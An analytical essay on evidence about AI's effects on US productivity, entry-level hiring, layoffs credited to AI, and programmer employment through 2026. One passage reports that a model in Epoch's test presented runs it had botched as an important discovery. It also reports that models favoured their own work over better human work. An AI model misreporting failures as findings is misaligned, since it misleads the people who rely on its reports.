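In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) explains his reasoning. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but output was still growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more.

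The revision was a small part of this. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so 403,000 fewer would raise measured productivity by about a quarter of a percentage point. The bigger question is why output grew so well when companies were hardly hiring.

Brynjolfsson explains this with a "J-curve". Companies that adopt a major technology first spend time and money reorganizing and training. Official statistics do not count this work as output, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. Computers followed a similar path. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to transform logistics and inventory. But the article reports little sign that companies have begun to reorganize around AI in this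 way.

Others think the gain has little to do with AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that it looks more like the end of labor hoarding. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. If a firm has 110 workers for 100 workers' worth of business and lets ten leave, output per worker rises 10% without any new technology. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of most large companies outside the technology giants. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics disagreed. He accepted that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, but pointed out that they were still shedding staff while their output boomed. He took this as evidence that AI was contributing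 a lot.

Revised figures in March 2026 strengthened the case that productivity had improved. Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI was visible in the data, changed his mind, and Imas did too. Furman calculated that productivity had grown 2.8% over the latest year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six.

If productivity growth averaged 2.2% a year over six years and 2.5% over the last two, it averaged about 2% over the first four, from late 2019 to late 2023. Few companies used generative AI for most of that time. Growth therefore rose by about half a percentage point, much less than the jump from 1.4% to 2.7% suggests. AI could plausibly account for some of that increase. The St. Louis Federal Reserve roughly estimates, from workers' own reports of time saved, that AI had raised productivity by at most 1.1–1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release. The Penn Wharton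 Budget Model, which uses a different measure of productivity, puts AI's contribution in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points.

Brynjolfsson himself said that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway describes Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. On Furman's figures, growth needs to average only about 1.2% over the remaining four years for Brynjolfsson to win, so he could win even if AI had contributed very little.

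### Finished products in late 2026

When *How to AI* came out, its law about finished products was a fair summary of what AI could do. The best test of that law is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated only if AI's version is at least as good. The best system automated 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. AI still failed on five projects out of six, but the law's "can't" had become too strong within six months of the book's publication.

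The research group Epoch AI tried the same thing with its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and were less dependable on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the test, so in that sense the models were producing prototypes.

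The same authors also give an exception, making a basic chart, which they had dropped because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that removes tasks once AI can do them will keep showing that AI cannot do the rest, so it understates how much work AI has already taken over.

Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings.

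The law about verification has held up better, though the reason for it is changing. Mims told SmartBrief that a human must review AI's work because hallucination, the tendency of AI to make things up, never goes away. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who endorsed Mims's book, tested Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations.

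The remaining mistakes can be harder to catch. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have to understand the experiment to catch that mistake, because looking up the facts would not expose it. This supports Mims's view that AI is most useful to people who know their field. A company can't simply ask AI to do the reviewing either, since Hong found that the models preferred their own work to better work by humans.

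## 2025 and 2026: entry-level hiring and layoffs credited to AI

While promoting *How to AI*, Mims conceded that AI might be disrupting entry-level hiring, but he was optimistic about programming, one of the most exposed professions. In March 2026 IT Brew asked him how technology workers should protect their careers after layoffs at companies such as Block, which owns Cash App and Square. He called the market "really brutal" but expected the number of programmers and other IT workers to grow eventually, even if AI does most of the coding. He expected developers to spend more time specifying software, planning its structure and evaluating code. His remarks about hiring and programmers could both be right, because a profession can grow while taking on fewer beginners.

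### Young workers on company payrolls

The best-known evidence about entry-level workers comes from the records of ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow employment by age and occupation. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

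In the first version of the study, with data to July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the exposed jobs saw no such decline. The comparison behind the 13% figure removes changes that affect a whole company. If a firm cuts every kind of job by 10% because sales are poor, it loses the same share of its young programmers and young stock clerks, and the comparison shows no effect of exposure.

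The gap grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. These figures include the effects of company-wide changes, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 13%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as the rest.

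Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Roughly a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so the size of this group depends heavily on hiring. If a company employs 100 people in the group and replaces only 20 of the 25 who age out, the group shrinks by 5% without any layoffs. Any hiring slowdown therefore shows up first among the young, whatever its cause. The reason to suspect AI is that young workers in jobs less exposed to it did well over the same period.

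Two other patterns support that suspicion. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they tend to work alongside it. It also fell among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while it rose among experienced workers whose jobs rely on knowledge gained through practice. This fits Mims's view that AI is most helpful to people who already know their field.

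### Interest rates and other explanations

Critics had other explanations from the start. According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, and others blamed remote work or excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. A Brookings review describes the main evidence for the interest-rate explanation. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Another group of researchers found much the same.

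Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations by sensitivity to rates, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity covers workers of all ages, so it might miss employers reacting to higher rates by cutting junior hiring in particular.

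They partly conceded the point about timing. After they controlled for company-wide changes, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attributed the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. This makes their case more believable, since the chatbots of early 2023 were too limited to replace many employees. But it also means that anyone who uses a chart starting in November 2022 to show AI's effect is probably including some losses that AI did not cause.

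The August 2026 revision adds further cautions. The company-adjusted estimates still point the same way, but they now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation, which weakens their best evidence against rival explanations. The gap also shrinks when they account for education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so part of the gap may come from young graduates struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

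If AI is responsible, junior jobs should decline most at the companies that use it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes two studies that disagree about this. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopters also removed tasks AI can do from their junior job postings. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged employees to use AI. Encouragement is an imperfect measure, because people use chatbots without being told to, but the Danish result is still hard to explain if AI is the main cause. A third study, by Lambert and Schindler, attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work, although the Stanford gap remains when Brynjolfsson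 and his coauthors control for remote work.

### Why the national figures look calm

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for signs of AI in the whole labor market. Brookings explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, a shrinking share of Americans would work in the occupations most at risk. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, reports that the mix of occupations has changed since 2022, but not fast enough to indicate a major disruption. People from jobs exposed to AI were not spending longer unemployed either. The finding still held with data through March 2026.

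This is compatible with the Stanford result. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the employees in the Stanford sample, and the two most exposed groups of occupations contained about two-thirds of employees of all ages. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, those in exposed jobs are about 5% of the total. A 19% shortfall among them would be about 1% of all employment, built up over three and a half years. The Yale researchers also rely on a government household survey that is too small to support firm conclusions about one age group in one set of occupations. And a measure of how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed misses graduates who never got such a job.

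The gap is larger for white-collar employment as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped found. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Here too, the researchers blame a lack of hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it had barely changed in the broader economy.

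The researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge may explain part of the gap. April 2023 came soon after that surge, so some decline since then was likely anyway. Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for why the total is below the pre-pandemic trend, but that trend is only a projection, and white-collar work might have grown more slowly even without AI.

Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports on a working paper by economists affiliated with the Census Bureau, who used administrative records to compare college majors before and after ChatGPT's release. Among the majors most exposed to AI, such as computer science, accounting and journalism, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within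 the industries that hire these graduates. The rest came from graduates going into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. The effects weakened with time since graduation but remained substantial for the most exposed majors.

The Stanford researchers, by contrast, found little change in base pay. But they measured the pay only of people who held the exposed jobs, so a computer science graduate working in a restaurant would not lower their figure. The Census economists found that the majors diverged immediately after ChatGPT's release, which again suggests that AI was not the only cause. Technology companies, which hire many computer science graduates, were cutting back at the time.

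### Block's 4,000 layoffs

Layoffs get more attention than reduced hiring, and Block's were among the most widely noticed. In February 2026 the company announced it would cut about 4,000 employees, roughly 40% of its staff. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed "smaller and flatter teams" and cited improvements in the models in late 2025. This looked like what Acemoglu had warned Mims about in 2024, a company using AI to cut staff instead of getting more from the people it had.

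In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call Block's layoffs a classic case of AI-washing, which means crediting AI for layoffs that a company would have made for other reasons. Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone but that she had seen very limited productivity gains. She was offered a 75% raise to stay, but she turned it down and quit.

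Over-hiring explains why Block had people to cut, but AI may still have influenced the decision. Dorsey may have sincerely but wrongly believed that AI could do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is likely, because an executive can build a quick prototype with AI without seeing how much more work it takes to finish a product. (Mims's law about prototypes makes a similar point.) In that case, AI caused the layoffs through Dorsey's expectations, even though it had not yet taken over the employees' tasks. Block's later hiring would be better evidence than Dorsey's announcement. If the company managed for years with 4,000 fewer people and its products did not suffer, his explanation would be more plausible, though Block might simply have employed too many people before.

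Job cuts based on what companies expect from AI seem to be common. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, published by Harvard Business Review, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

Snap, which owns Snapchat, cut about 1,000 people in April 2026, and its chief executive mainly credited AI. But an activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and 150 of the cuts covered many kinds of role in one division, augmented reality. If AI coding tools were the reason, one would expect the cuts to fall on programmers across the company. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, journalists linked the decision to AI, but Intuit's chief executive said AI had nothing to do with it.

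### What the layoff counts measure

Many news reports about AI layoffs rely on data from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts American employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. Rogelberg reports that employers attributed 55,000 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. The AI cuts equaled about one in 3,000 US payroll jobs.

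Employers announced about 300,000 layoffs in the first four months of 2026, 10% fewer than a year earlier, according to Business Report's *AI isn’t crushing the labor market* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. The technology industry accounted for more than 85,000 of them.

The tally depends on the reasons employers choose to give for cuts. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, told Rogelberg that a chief executive would rather talk about adapting to a changing world than admit to years of bad management. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than money problems. The tally can also be too low, because it counts announced cuts and misses companies that quietly stop recruiting graduates, which is where the payroll data show the largest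 effect.

But employers have rarely cited AI in layoff notices to New York State. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox for AI to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as evidence against AI-driven layoffs, but it has the same weakness as the Challenger count, because a company may want investors, but not regulators, to think it is replacing people with AI.

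Confidential surveys reduce this problem, though executives may still not know the answer. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues in February 2026. Nearly 90% of the executives said AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years, Fortune reports. If a company fills nine junior positions instead of ten, its chief executive may not think of that as an effect of AI. But the answers make it unlikely that AI had caused mass layoffs by then.

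That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a summit in India that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI was also displacing some workers. He did not know the proportions. Altman has a commercial reason to make AI sound powerful, so his admission about AI-washing is stronger evidence than his claim about displacement. The payroll studies are better evidence of displacement, and they suggest it has happened mostly through companies leaving jobs unfilled.

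### Programmers by age

Mims's forecast about programmers is harder to test because he gave no date. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in July 2026, shows that employment has fallen sharply since November 2022 among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. In January, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the fall for the youngest group at about 20%. The dashboard covers 25,000 companies that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so it leaves out new companies, including AI startups that may be hiring programmers.

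The number of beginners can fall sharply without reducing the total number of developers. Suppose one developer in ten is aged 22 to 25. A 20% fall in that group removes 2% of all developers, and the number of older developers needs to grow by only a little over 2% to make up for it. Mims could therefore be right about the total number of programmers even if people leaving college find it much harder to get programming jobs.

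Narayanan and Kapoor share his optimism and offer a reason for it. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that works for its users, and argue that AI speeds up mainly the writing. Their account closely matches the change in the job that Mims described to IT Brew. It may also explain the split by age, since companies have traditionally given beginners well-defined code to write and left the other decisions to experienced staff.

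Whether the profession grows will depend on demand, as it did for weavers. If instant coding let each programmer produce 67% more, as in the earlier example, demand for software would have to grow 67% to keep the same number of programmers employed, or about 5% a year for a decade. That is plausible for something as useful as software. But if AI also took over half of the remaining work, demand would have to more than triple.

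The profession also needs new people. Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass researchers worry young workers will lose the chance to gain experience as AI takes over routine entry-level tasks. A company that wants developers with ten years' experience in 2036 can train beginners now or hope to hire experienced developers from other companies later. If most companies wait, there will be fewer experienced developers to hire, even if demand for them has grown as Mims expects.
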